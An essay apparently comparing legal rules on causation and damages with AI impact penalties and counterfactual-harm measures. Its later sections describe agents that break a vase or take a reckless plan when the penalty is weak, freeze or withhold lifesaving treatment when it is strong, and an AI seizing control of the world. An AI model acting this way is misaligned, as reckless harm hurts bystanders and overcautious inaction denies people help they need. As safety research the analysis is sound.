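No record exists of what a school would have decided after a hearing it never held. Some American judges answer such questions confidently and others refuse to answer them, responses that Strassfeld (1992), in *If*, calls "bravado" and "dread". In 1920, an appeal court thought it "pure conjecture" whether a life preserver would have saved a man who drowned beside a barge that carried none. The legal scholar John Leubsdorf, whom Strassfeld quotes, saw little difference between a treatise on unicorns and a finding that a school would have had 158 white pupils and 110 black ones if nobody had breached the Constitution.

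Strassfeld himself is less pessimistic. Nobody objects to the claim that a crystal glass would have shattered if someone had dropped it. Some claims about what would have happened are as safe as that one and others are hopeless, so courts need a rule for the many in between.

### More likely than not

In civil cases, a party who has to prove something usually succeeds by showing that it is more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. Teng cites *Tabet v Gett*, a 2010 Australian case, for the point that the law then treats whatever the party has proved "as certain". A claimant who is 60 per cent likely to be right therefore receives as much as one who is 99 per cent likely to be right.

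The alternative is proportional recovery, under which the award is the loss multiplied by the probability that it would not have happened without the wrong. Suppose a claimant has lost £100,000 and only causation is in dispute. The table compares the two methods when that probability is 60 per cent and when it is 40 per cent. The lower rows assume that there are 100 identical claims and that the percentages are accurate.

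| | 60 per cent | 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Each award, all-or-nothing | £100,000 | Nothing |
| Each award, proportional | £60,000 | £40,000 |
| Loss that the wrongs really caused in 100 claims | £6 million | £4 million |
| Total paid, all-or-nothing | £10 million | Nothing |
| Total paid, proportional | £6 million | £4 million |
| Sum of the errors in each award, all-or-nothing | £4 million | £4 million |
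| Sum of the errors in each award, proportional | £4.8 million | £4.8 million |

All-or-nothing proof gives most claimants exactly the right sum. If the probability of causation is 60 per cent, all 100 claimants receive £100,000, though only 60 of them deserve it. Proportional recovery gives no claimant the right sum, but wrongdoers as a group pay for exactly the harm they did. The difference matters most when a defendant does the same thing repeatedly. If a firm's carelessness is in each case only 40 per cent likely to have caused the damage, the firm never pays anything under all-or-nothing proof, however many people it injures.

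### Lost chances

English courts do sometimes award a proportion of the full loss. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a theatre manager ran a newspaper beauty contest in which twelve winners would receive three-year stage engagements. Eva Chaplin was one of fifty finalists, but her invitation to the final selection arrived too late for her to attend. She could not show that she would probably have won, since a finalist's chance was on average only 24 per cent. The Court of Appeal nevertheless upheld the jury's award of £100, because the manager had deprived her of a chance that was worth something. The engagements paid between £3 and £5 a week, which averages £624 over three years, and 24 per cent of that is about £150. The lower award is plausible given what she could earn elsewhere.

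In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), the Court of Appeal applied both methods. A company bought a business after its solicitors failed to warn it that the contract no longer protected it against certain liabilities under old leases. With proper advice, it might have asked the seller for better protection, and the seller might have agreed. The court required the company to prove on the balance of probabilities that it would have asked. The company then needed to show only a real or substantial chance that the seller would have agreed, and its damages would reflect the size of that chance.

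Suppose £100,000 was at stake, the company was 60 per cent likely to ask, and the seller was 40 per cent likely to agree if asked. The court treats the asking as certain and awards £40,000, although the chance of both things happening is only 24 per cent. If the company was 45 per cent likely to ask and the seller was sure to agree, the court awards nothing, although the overall chance is now 45 per cent. One defence of this, though it leaves the results just as odd, is that a company should be able to give convincing evidence about its own decisions, while a stranger's decisions are beyond its control.

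Courts have been reluctant to extend damages for lost chances to medical negligence. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a 13-year-old boy injured his hip falling from a tree, and a hospital took five days to diagnose the injury. The trial judge thought it 75 per cent likely that he would have become disabled even with prompt treatment, and awarded 25 per cent of the full damages for the disability. The House of Lords overturned that award because the boy had failed to prove that the delay had probably caused his disability.

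### When the wrongdoer has the evidence

Sometimes the defendant's own actions prevent the claimant from proving a loss. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was worth. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and gave him back the empty setting. The goldsmith would not produce the stones, so nobody could value them. The judge told the jury to assume they were of the best quality that would fit the setting, unless the goldsmith showed otherwise.

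The rule works well there because the goldsmith could end the uncertainty by producing the stones, and he had good reason to do so if they were poor. In *Haft v Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), the California Supreme Court reached a similar result even though the hotel could not end the uncertainty. A father and his young son had drowned in a hotel pool with no lifeguard and no warning sign, and nobody saw how it happened. Because a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, the court required the hotel to prove that its failures had not caused the deaths.

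Taken literally, this reasoning would apply to almost every serious injury. The hospital that injured the child in the Sheffield case also destroyed nearly all the evidence of what career she would have had. But courts do not assume that every injured baby would have earned a surgeon's income. The two sides in that case agreed to assume she would have had an ordinary working life. The hospital knew no more than anyone else about the career she would have had, so a harsh assumption against it would not have produced any evidence.

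### Whether there is anything to find

These rules assume that an answer exists, even if the evidence is too weak to reveal it. Michael Pratt objects to the would-have-happened counterfactual because he thinks no answer exists, in which case more witnesses would not help.

Teng replies that a court is often no better placed to know what did happen. Two people may disagree about what they said in an unrecorded conversation years ago, and a judge with no other evidence still has to decide. Teng also argues that it makes no practical difference whether the world is deterministic, meaning that its present state fixes everything that follows. The mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position and could calculate the whole future, but no judge can do that. Judges would have to rely on probabilities even if there were a definite answer about what would have happened,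 so Teng sees no reason for them to stop doing so when there may not be one.

This explains how courts can proceed, but it does not fully answer the objection. The disputed conversation took place in particular words, so a recording could prove the judge wrong, but there can be no recording of a conversation that never happened. Teng prefers the would-have-happened counterfactual partly because he thinks it is closest to the truth, and that reason is weaker if there is no truth about what would have happened. His arguments from fairness and from scientific testing depend less on there being such a truth.

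If Pratt is right, there may still be facts about chances. Nobody can say how an untossed coin would have landed, but it had an even chance of landing heads. Helen Reece, a legal scholar whom Teng quotes on indeterminism, used this idea to defend the law on lost chances. When the boy in *Hotson* reached the hospital, it was already settled whether enough blood vessels were intact to save his hip, so all-or-nothing proof was appropriate. When Chaplin missed her appointment, the manager had not yet chosen his winners, so she could lose only a chance. Reece's distinction fits these two cases well, but it would also suggest proportional awards in many cases where courts now make a firm finding about what a defendant would have decided.

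### Leaving most of the world out

Fell and Field, in *The Actual Loss Illusion*, doubt that courts try to reconstruct the but-for world at all. They borrow an example from the legal theorist Ernest Weinrib, in which a careless driver injures someone who is on the way to the airport. The injured person misses a flight that crashes and kills everyone on board. If a court fully compared what happened with what would have happened, it would find that the driver saved the person's life and owes nothing. In practice, a court would ignore the crash and award damages for the injury. Fell and Field argue that every wrong has further good and bad effects, and that courts disregard nearly all of them even when they are known. They conclude that claimants never or almost never receive compensation for their actual loss.

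Courts also decide which parts of the but-for world count towards damages, and better evidence of what would have happened would not settle that. In *Amaca v Latz* (2018), the company Amaca had negligently caused a retired man's fatal cancer, which shortened his life by about 16 years. In those years he would have drawn a pension from his employment and a state age pension. The High Court of Australia let him recover the employment pension but not the state pension, because only the employment pension was connected to his capacity to earn. In *Powercor v Thomas* (2012), a negligently caused bushfire damaged a farmer's property, and other people repaired some of it for free. The farmer still recovered the market cost of those repairs.

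Fell and Field argue that a loss alone never justifies damages. The court must also have a reason to make this defendant pay for that kind of loss. This judgement is hard to see in the familiar headings of damages, such as lost earnings and medical costs, because lawyers made it long ago. Fell and Field accept that courts could reach the same results by treating actual loss as the rule and everything else as an exception, but they think this approach encourages judges to conceal their real reasons.

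Their argument is stronger on which consequences count than on how large they are. Once the court had decided that Latz's employment pension counted, it still had to work out what he would have drawn. The rules make proof much easier by limiting how much a court has to imagine, though it still has to imagine something. A judge assessing lost wages does not have to ask whom the claimant would have married, or what the weather would have been.

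### Chaos and the incentive to do nothing

An impact penalty has no such headings unless the designer supplies them. This hardly mattered in the 2018 gridworlds, where the agents had a perfect model of what would follow from doing nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that outside a gridworld, everything an AI does or does not do changes the arrangement of particles, and the differences grow with time. Many real environments, such as the weather, are chaotic, which means a tiny disturbance now leads to a very different state later.

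Lindner and colleagues explain that if almost any action makes the future differ greatly from the baseline, every action incurs a large penalty and the agent does best by doing nothing. The designer can reduce the penalty's scale β until the agent starts to work, but this also shrinks the penalty for real damage.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 0.1 points for the extra time it takes to go round a vase instead of through it. Just moving about changes 1,000 small details of the world, each counting as a deviation of 1, and breaking the vase adds one more deviation. Doing nothing scores 0.

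| β | Deliver and go round the vase | Deliver and break the vase | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 − 500 = −490.1 | 10 − 500.5 = −490.5 | Stays where it is |
| 0.005 | 9.9 − 5 = 4.9 | 10 − 5.005 = 4.995 | Breaks the vase |

No value of β makes the robot both spare the vase and make deliveries, because it spares the vase only when β is above 0.1 and makes deliveries only when β is below about 0.01. Lindner and colleagues warn that even where a suitable value exists, a designer who lowers β in fixed steps may skip it and go from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

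The problem is more serious if chaotic effects come from actions an agent can't avoid, such as moving, rather than ones it can, such as firing a weapon. It also gets worse as agents get better at prediction. An agent with a crude model doesn't foresee that its movements will alter next month's weather, so it isn't penalized for them. One with a powerful physics engine might foresee many more of these effects and stay still to avoid the penalty. Weakening its predictions would let it move again, but it would then miss the harm the penalty is meant to prevent.

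### Coarser descriptions and probabilities

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world in less detail. The designer picks many varied measurements, perhaps billions, and treats two worlds as the same if all the measurements agree. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The position of a single atom would not affect these measurements, but an AI that was taking over the world could hardly avoid changing some of them.

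They combine this with a second idea, which is to compare probabilities instead of two particular futures. Let X be the event that the AI switches on, ¬X the event that it does not, and V_w the list of measurements in a world w. One version of the penalty is

$$R = \max_{w} \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \lnot X) \right|$$

Each possible list of measurements has a probability with the AI on and a probability with the AI off. R is the largest difference between the two for any list.

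In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He has apricots instead of biscuits, which helps to sway him towards Alice, and she wins by his vote. If the penalty compares the actual future with the one future in which the AI was off, the AI has changed who governs, though nobody could have predicted this at breakfast. If the penalty, R, instead compares probabilities and the only measurement is who wins, R is 0, because Alice had an even chance either way. An AI that bribed enough voters to raise her chance from 50 to 95 per cent would get an R of 0.45.

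This seems the right way to treat the breakfast, but the formula has a weakness when there are many measurements. Suppose that without the AI there are a million equally likely lists, and that with it there are a million different ones, also equally likely. The AI is certain to change the list, yet R is only one in a million, because no single list's probability changes by more than that. Adding up the differences, instead of taking the largest, would detect the change. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the formula. They also concede that an extremely powerful AI could set all the measurements to any values, so the penalty has to stop it before it gains that much control.

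Describing the world coarsely does not remove chaos. Lindner and colleagues note that a disturbance can grow until it affects even broad measurements, such as the weather over a city. A capable agent might also change how it represents the world, and the designer would then lose control over how coarse the description is. Lindner and colleagues are more hopeful about comparing probabilities. The agent would average over every disturbance it did not cause, once for its plan and once for the baseline, and the penalty would measure the gap between the two averages.

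Something like the first idea was already in use, since attainable utility ignores any detail that affects none of its chosen goals. Turner and others had extended it to more complex environments by 2020. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working penalty that compared probabilities. Tong and colleagues still used the stepwise inaction baseline in their 2025 altruism experiments.

### What perfect experiments leave open

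Even if someone did build it and the probabilities were exactly right, they would not be enough to work out how many people the agent had harmed. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. The second cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent.

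| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Would have died untreated, but survive | 30% | 40% |
| Would have survived untreated, but die | 0% | 10% |

Both treatments save a net 30 per cent of patients, so a trial that counts survivors would show no difference between them. Doctors prefer the first because it kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues turn this preference into a penalty by subtracting the expected harm from an action's score, after multiplying the harm by a number that sets how strongly the agent should avoid it. If that number is 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7. But the agent can calculate the harm only with a causal model of how each kind of patient would respond to each choice.

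A simpler case shows how little we can learn from the survival figures. In a perfect trial, half the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. Perhaps the drug does nothing, and the same people would recover either way. Or perhaps it cures everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and keeps everyone else ill.

| Type of patient | Drug does nothing | Drug reverses every outcome |
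|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without it | 50% | 0% |
| Recovers only with it | 0% | 50% |
| Recovers only without it | 0% | 50% |
| Recovers in neither case | 50% | 0% |

Both columns give exactly the same trial results, and so does any mixture of them. The share harmed may therefore be anything from 0 to 50 per cent. A larger trial would not narrow the range, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it. In general, if a share p₀ recovers without the drug and p₁ with it, then

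$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; \text{share harmed} \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1)$$

The upper limit holds because everyone harmed would recover without the drug but fails to recover with it, so the share harmed cannot exceed the share of people in either group. The lower limit holds because, if fewer people recover with the drug than without it, at least the difference must have been harmed. For the two treatments above, p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.8, so the share harmed lies between 0 and 20 per cent.

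A court would struggle with such evidence. Suppose a patient took the 50–50 drug without being warned of its risks, did not recover, and says she would have recovered without it. If the drug harms 10 per cent of patients, they make up a fifth of those who took it and did not recover, so she is only 20 per cent likely to be right. If it harms 40 per cent, she is 80 per cent likely to be right. The trial fits both figures, but under all-or-nothing proof she would win only with the second. She needs evidence about herself or about how the drug works, such as signs of poisoning.

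*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) applies the same mathematics to what an observer can learn about an AI. It represents the AI's decisions by a causal model and counts any probability that follows from that model as the AI's belief. It assumes that the model correctly predicts the results of each decision. An observer who has seen every decision and every result can still only place the AI's belief about the chance of harm within a range. If the recovery rate is 50 per cent with and without the decision, the range is again 0 to 50 per cent, and both ends are consistent with the AI's behaviour. (The printed formula appears to use the recovery rate where the paper's definition calls for the failure rate, but the two are equal here.) Watching a medical AI for longer would therefore not show whether its model treats a drug as harmless or as dangerous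 to half the people who take it.

The drug example also shows a drawback of comparing probabilities. If nobody can tell in advance which patients are which, the probability of any given number of recoveries is the same with and without the drug, so the penalty is 0 in both columns of the table. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted this result for the breakfast, where one unpredictable outcome replaced another, but it is much less welcome when people's lives are at stake.

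### Who bears the doubt

A legal system can make the claimant bear the doubt, as the balance of probabilities does when the claimant's case is only 40 per cent likely to be true. It can also divide the doubt between the parties, as in *Chaplin*, or make the wrongdoer bear it, as in *Armory*. The designer of a harm penalty has much the same options when the harm is known only within a range.

| Who bears the doubt | Damages for a £100,000 loss at 40 per cent | Harm that the penalty counts, if the range is 0 to 50 per cent |
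|---|---|---|
| The person who may have been harmed | Nothing | 0 |
| Both | £40,000 | A figure in between, such as 25 per cent |
| Whoever may have caused the harm | £100,000 | 50 per cent |

The designer has less support for the middle row than the court does. A judge who awards 40 per cent has some evidence for that figure, but nothing in the trial gives the designer a reason to prefer 25 per cent to 5 or 45.

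An agent that counts the highest possible harm can withhold treatments that would save lives. The first treatment, for example, harms nobody and raises survival from 50 to 80 per cent, but an agent that has only the survival rates must allow for harm to up to 20 per cent of patients. If it multiplies harm by 2, treating scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and doing nothing scores 0.5, so it withholds the treatment and 30 more patients in every 100 die. A designer might still consider the rule safe and defend it as the judge in *Armory* could have done, on the ground that whoever creates a risk should bear the uncertainty about it. But the goldsmith paid with his own money, while an agent has none and other people suffer for its caution.

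Lindner and colleagues mention that a high penalty can also be used to make the agent stop and ask its designer. The designer may know no more than the agent about which patients the drug would harm. But unlike a judge, who hears the case after the harm, the designer could look for evidence of how the drug works before anyone takes it.

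## Can a rule for repairing harm be turned into a constraint on future acts?

Courts award damages after the harm, but people who expect to pay them have a reason to prevent it. Suppose a firm's vans have a 1 per cent chance of causing £10,000 of damage on each trip. If the firm has to pay for the damage, each trip costs it £100 on average. A warning device that halves the risk would save it £50 a trip, so if the device costs £40 a trip, the firm will buy it without being ordered to. Economists therefore treat expected damages as a price on risky conduct. An impact penalty works in a similar way, by reducing the reward an AI system gets for actions with large effects.

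Courts usually assess an act after the harm has happened, while a driver or an AI agent has to choose beforehand. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 2000) illustrates the difference with an American case from 1899, in which a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. At a lower speed the streetcar would have been somewhere else when the tree came down, so the speeding passes the but-for test. But a tree can fall anywhere along the line, and speeding did not make the streetcar more likely to be under one. A driver choosing a speed can respond only to the chance of harm, because he does not know when a tree will fall.

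Some American scholars have proposed a form of liability that looks ahead in the same way. A company would pay people for exposing them to a risk, whether or not they later fell ill. Suppose it exposes 1,000 people to a 1 per cent chance of an illness that costs each sufferer £50,000. Ordinary damages would give about ten people £50,000 each, while the proposal would give all 1,000 people £500 each. The company pays about £500,000 either way, but sooner under the proposal, which matters if the illness takes decades to appear. But as Ben-Shahar points out, most of the money goes to people who stay healthy, and those who fall ill receive far too little. An impact penalty avoids this problem because it doesn't involve compensating anyone.

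### Paying for what care cannot prevent

Economists have also asked what happens when people must pay for harm that more care would not have prevented. In a hypothetical example adapted from Ben-Shahar, a car maker earns £500 on each car before accident costs. Brake failures cost an average of £300 a car. Better brakes cost £100 a car and reduce the average cost of brake failures to £100. Accidents on bad roads cost another £400 a car, whichever brakes it has.

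| | Maker pays for brake failures | Maker pays for brake failures and bad roads |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the car with better brakes | £300 | −£100 |
| Sells the car with ordinary brakes | £200 | −£200 |
| Sells no car | £0 | £0 |

Better brakes are worth £100 to the maker in both columns, so the extra liability does not change how much care the maker takes, but it does make the maker stop selling cars. The legal economist Steven Shavell calls this kind of liability "crushing". The delivery robot that stayed still because every movement changed 1,000 details of the world had the same problem. An agent in the sushi restaurant has another option, which is to prevent the change by taking the dish off the belt. A penalty should therefore leave out changes the agent cannot avoid and changes it should not prevent.

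### Prices and sanctions

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter 1984) distinguishes two ways the law can make harmful conduct expensive. A price rises steadily with the harm, and anyone willing to pay it may go ahead. A sanction rises abruptly at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct, to stop people from crossing it. According to Yelderman, Cooter advises using a price when officials can measure the harm more cheaply than they can work out the right standard of conduct, and a sanction when the standard is easier to find.

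Yelderman uses the distinction to show what happens if courts subtract the harm that a defendant could have done lawfully. In his model, a polluter gains $1 from each unit of emissions. The law allows 15 units, which do about $9 of harm to a neighbour, and the polluter is liable if it emits more.

If the court subtracts the $9 of lawful harm, the polluter pays only for the harm it causes beyond the 15-unit limit. It then pollutes up to about 20 units, where one more unit would add more than $1 to the damages. If the court subtracts nothing, the polluter owes at least $9 as soon as it passes the limit. It stops at 15 units because going to 20 would gain it only $5.

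Subtracting the lawful harm also changes when the neighbour will sue. If a lawsuit costs $10, she will not bring one until the damages exceed $10. They do so at about 17 units if the court subtracts nothing, but only at about 25 if it subtracts the lawful harm. The polluter could therefore exceed the limit by a wide margin and pay nothing. An impact penalty does not have this weakness, since it applies without anyone bringing a claim.

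Refusing the subtraction has a drawback, though. If the extra emissions benefit the polluter more than they harm the neighbour, stopping at the limit gives up a net gain. Yelderman suggests looking at the surrounding law for clues about whether damages are meant as a sanction or a price. American competition law automatically triples damages, which suggests that Congress wanted a sanction. Contract law does not allow punitive damages, which suggests that its damages are meant as a price.

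### The fence

Under negligence law, a careful person pays nothing and a careless one pays damages, so liability seems to jump, like a sanction, when care falls below the required level. Kahan (1989), in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule*, argued that this jump disappears once a court measures the loss against careful conduct. Ben-Shahar explains the point with Kahan's example of a sports ground that needs a 10-foot fence, where the owner builds one of 9 feet. The owner's carelessness matters only for balls that cross between 9 and 10 feet, since a ball that crosses at 12 feet, for example, would have cleared the 10-foot fence too.

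Suppose each escaping ball does £100 of damage and each foot of fence costs £500 a year. The other figures are also invented.

| Height of fence | Yearly cost of fence | Balls over it each year | Damages if a careless owner pays for every ball | Damages if he pays only for balls that 10 feet would have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 feet | £4,000 | 35 | £3,500 | £1,500 |
| 9 feet | £4,500 | 27 | £2,700 | £700 |
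| 10 feet | £5,000 | 20 | £0 | £0 |
| 11 feet | £5,500 | 16 | £0 | £0 |

Ten feet is the right height here because the tenth foot costs £500 and prevents £700 of damage, while the eleventh costs £500 and prevents only £400. Ten feet is also the owner's cheapest choice under either rule, but the rules differ in how much the owner owes if the fence is slightly shorter. If it is one inch short, about 0.6 more balls a year get over. An owner who pays for every ball owes about £2,060, while one who pays only for the extra balls owes about £60.

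This matters when the owner is unsure what height a court will require. Suppose he thinks the court is 30 per cent likely to require 11 feet. If he would have to pay for every ball, his expected damages with a 10-foot fence are £600, so he spends £500 on an eleventh foot that is not worth building. If he would have to pay only for the four balls the extra foot would stop, his expected damages are £120, so he keeps the fence at 10 feet.

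A penalty that compares an agent with a careful one would also rise gradually from zero, so a designer who set the standard slightly wrong would not cause the agent to stop work. But an agent that drove slightly too fast would receive only a very small penalty, and would speed whenever the task's reward was high enough. Miceli (2006) defends gradual liability of this kind for people whose costs of care differ. His rule sets a very high standard and increases liability the further people fall below it, so that each person chooses the level of care that suits their own costs.

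### Counterfactual harm

The nearest formal counterpart to damages comes from Richens and colleagues, whose two treatments with equal survival rates showed that survival figures alone can hide harm. They define the harm done by an action as

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\;\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here a is the action the agent took, x the circumstances and y the outcome. The default action is ā, and y* is an outcome it might have produced instead. U measures how good each result is for the person affected. The formula averages the person's shortfall against every outcome that the default might have produced, given what really happened.

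Suppose a patient takes a drug and ends up with a U of 0.4. The model gives a 70 per cent chance that she would have ended up at 0.9 without the drug and a 30 per cent chance that she would have ended up at 0.1. The harm is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. The chance that the drug helped her does not reduce this figure, because the formula counts only losses.

Richens and colleagues let the default vary with the question. They would measure the harm a medicine does against a placebo, and the harm from a negligent medical decision against standard clinical practice. The second comparison is close to the one a court would make.

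The agent then maximises U − λh, where h is harm and λ is the agent's aversion to it. An action's average advantage over the default provably equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, where benefit is defined for gains in the same way as harm is for losses. So the agent counts each unit of benefit once and each unit of harm 1 + λ times. When λ is 1, the effect on its choices is like that of a court that doubles damages.

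Their investment example shows how harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. Alice invests $80 and expects a return that averages $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant may multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that cares only about the average multiplies by 20, which could turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 one. An assistant that dislikes variation, however strongly, never makes the trade. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, because it treats the market's swings as though it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant compares each choice with leaving the investment alone, and either multiplies the investment or makes the trade.

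Richens and colleagues prove that a designer cannot get the same behaviour in every environment by the simpler method of adjusting the reward for each outcome. Their theorem covers any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. For each such objective, the link between actions and outcomes could change so that the objective favours a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains afterwards. An action is needlessly harmful if another would be at least as good for the person on average and do less expected harm. The theorem requires a default action and at least two alternatives, none of them so good that its worst result matches another's best.

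The two treatments show why. A designer notices that the second treatment kills some patients who would otherwise have lived, and penalises the agent more for a death after it than for a death after the first. Later the disease changes, and the treatments swap effects. Both still save 80 per cent of patients, so the adjusted reward still favours the first treatment, which now kills the 10 per cent it used to spare. The theorem shows that such a change is possible, not that it is likely. It also does not solve the problem that even perfect trials leave the amount of harm uncertain. An agent needs a correct causal model to avoid harm reliably.

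Richens and colleagues tried their method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model that other researchers had built from randomised trials to predict how much a daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. The default was no drug, and harm meant worse symptoms than the patient would have had without the drug. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with λ at 0 and 17.3 mg with λ at 100. Giving up 0.2 per cent of the drug's average effect halved the expected harm, and giving up 2 per cent cut it by 90 per cent.

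These figures come from a model, and nobody tested the lower dose on patients. The measure also ignores the drug's other side effects. The result is still useful because it shows that reducing harm can involve little loss of benefit when the benefit curve is nearly flat.

Beckers and colleagues later disputed this definition, preferring to measure harm against a default level of wellbeing rather than a default action. Richens and colleagues reply that some harmless actions would count as harmful under the rival definition, and that it would be impossible to compute for the aripiprazole model, in which doses and results vary continuously. Bellot and colleagues used the mathematics behind the original definition to find limits on inferring an AI's beliefs.

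### A penalty built from legal rules

The legal rules can be assembled into a penalty of this general kind. The version below is an illustration made up for this comparison, and none of the works discussed here proposes it. At each step, the agent loses β times the increase in L:

$$L_t=\sum_{i,k}w_k\,\max\{0,\;V_{ik}(c_t)-V_{ik}(s_t)\},\qquad \text{penalty}_t=\beta\,(L_{t+1}-L_t)$$

Each i is a person and each k is one of that person's interests, such as health or a particular vase. V measures how well the interest is doing, and w is its weight. The actual state is sₜ. The baseline cₜ is the state the world would be in if the agent had done its task carefully and lawfully since it took control. Five rules fix the details:

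- Only losses count, and a gain to one person or interest never cancels a loss to another.
- Careful, lawful performance of the task is the default.
- The baseline leaves out other people's wrongs but keeps illness, weather and other misfortunes.
- The baseline runs from the moment the agent took control, so the agent gets no credit for damage it has already done.
- If the agent repairs an interest, it gets back the points it lost for damaging that interest.

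Without a limit, the third rule would penalize the agent for losses unrelated to its conduct, such as a burglary elsewhere in town. A loss therefore counts only if the agent's departure from careful conduct helped cause it. Effects that occur after the agent has finished also count, and a single simulation at the end estimates them.

The fifth rule follows from penalizing changes in L. Naiff and Goel describe an earlier penalty with the same structure and report that its total depends only on how the final state compares with the baseline. Here, the penalties at each step add up to β times the final L. An agent that breaks a window and mends it incurs no net penalty, and it cannot earn points by doing so repeatedly.

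For the test cases, suppose a meal and a vase are each worth 1, a cup of coffee 0.1, and a passenger's safety and car together 50.

| Case | What the agent does | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi on the belt | Walks round the dish | 0 |
| Sushi on the belt | Takes the dish away | 1 |
| Vase on the belt | Saves the vase and keeps it safe | 0 |
| Vase on the belt | Saves the vase and puts it back | 1 |
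| Front door | Closes it on the way to the shop | 0 |
| Front door | Leaves it open | 1 |
| Car on a bend | Steers smoothly | 0 |
| Car on a bend | Turns sharply and spills the coffee | 0.1 |
| Car on a bend | Lets go of the wheel | 50 |

The penalty favours what people want in all four cases, which none of the three standard baselines does. This result is less impressive because whoever defined careful conduct had already supplied most of the answers, by deciding, for example, that a careful agent keeps a rescued vase safe and shuts the door behind it.

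This baseline also fails when the cases change slightly. Suppose the car is doing 30 mph when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. A careful human driver needs 23 metres to stop and would hit her. The agent reacts faster and could stop in 15. If it waits to brake until a careful human would have, it hits her at the same speed as in the baseline. She is no worse off than in the baseline, so the agent incurs no penalty. The designer could instead require as much care as this agent can take, but would then have to revise the standard whenever the agent improved.

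If an agent leaves a door open, putting a vase at risk, and a neighbour closes it, the vase survives and the agent receives no penalty. The agent may then learn to rely on neighbours. But a designer who penalised it anyway would be doing so for harm that never happened, which courts avoid when they award damages.

Suppose next that the agent has no instructions about the vase on the belt and passes it. Careful conduct does not normally include rescuing other people's property, so the agent may let the vase fall. It may also ignore a person trapped in a vat, unless the designer has added a duty to rescue.

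The sum leaves out harm that affects no listed interest. In the sushi restaurant, the diner's meal counts because a person loses it. If the agent instead poisoned the wild birds outside, and nobody's listed interests included birds, the penalty would be zero. The sum can also miss temporary losses. If an agent takes someone's car for a month and returns it undamaged, L is zero at the end unless the designer separately lists the use of the car during that month, which no later act can restore.

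### Supplying the duties

Impact penalties were meant to spare designers from writing down everything an agent should and should not do, and a penalty based on careful conduct requires that work again. One reply is that designers never escaped it. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised according to the mass of waste it releases. The penalty favours a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. Raising the penalty may shut the plant down, and lowering it does not make the agent prefer the harmless reaction. The designer therefore still has to specify that toxic waste is worse than harmless substances such as oxygen.

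Naiff and Goel give a more extreme example. An AI might calculate that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Killing every human being would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. A formula that treats all physical changes alike therefore cannot separate the changes that matter from those that don't.

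These examples show that some judgement about value is unavoidable, but not that designers need as much of it as the law uses. Ranking poison below oxygen takes one fact, while describing careful driving through a town takes thousands, and a court, unlike a designer, decides what reasonable care required after it knows what happened. Cooter's advice about information strengthens the objection, because a price requires someone to measure harm, a sanction requires someone to know the standard, and the assembled penalty requires both.

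A baseline defined by a standard of conduct seems most practical where people have already written the standard for other purposes. Hospitals have treatment guidelines, roads have speed limits, and a software company can label which of an agent's tools have irreversible effects. In an unfamiliar setting with no such rules, the designer may do better with a cruder penalty and a no-op baseline, in which the agent does nothing.

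### Harm that cannot be made good

The make-whole principle requires only what money can do, and no payment restores a life. After a death, the agent cannot repair the harm, because it can never return the interest to its baseline. Any finite penalty also implies that a large enough reward would justify the death. Courts face a version of this problem, but they do not let anyone buy permission in advance, and criminal law forbids many of the same acts regardless of what the wrongdoer can pay.

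Damages also stop deterring people who cannot pay them. A firm with £1 million loses £1 million whether it does £1 million or £100 million of damage. Ben-Shahar gives this as one reason some economists prefer safety regulation for catastrophic risks, since a regulator can act before the harm. An agent whose designer caps its penalty is in the same position as the firm. Once it has reached the cap, further harm does not increase its penalty, just as an agent trained with unreachability could break ninety-nine more vases without being penalized further.

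Removing the cap does not deal with very large rewards. The table uses four invented plans to compare a penalty on harm with a limit of 2 units.

| Plan | Reward | Harm | Score with β at 3.5 | Score with β at 4.5 | Allowed by the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Cautious | 6 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Ordinary | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Reckless | 50 | 12 | 8 | −4 | No |

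The agent chooses the reckless plan when β is below 4 and switches to the cautious one when β is just above 4. No value of β makes it choose the ordinary plan, which is the best of those within the limit. Lindner and colleagues suggest that designers could think of β as the value at which an agent with a penalty would behave like an agent with a limit. This helps in choosing β when such a value exists, but here it does not.

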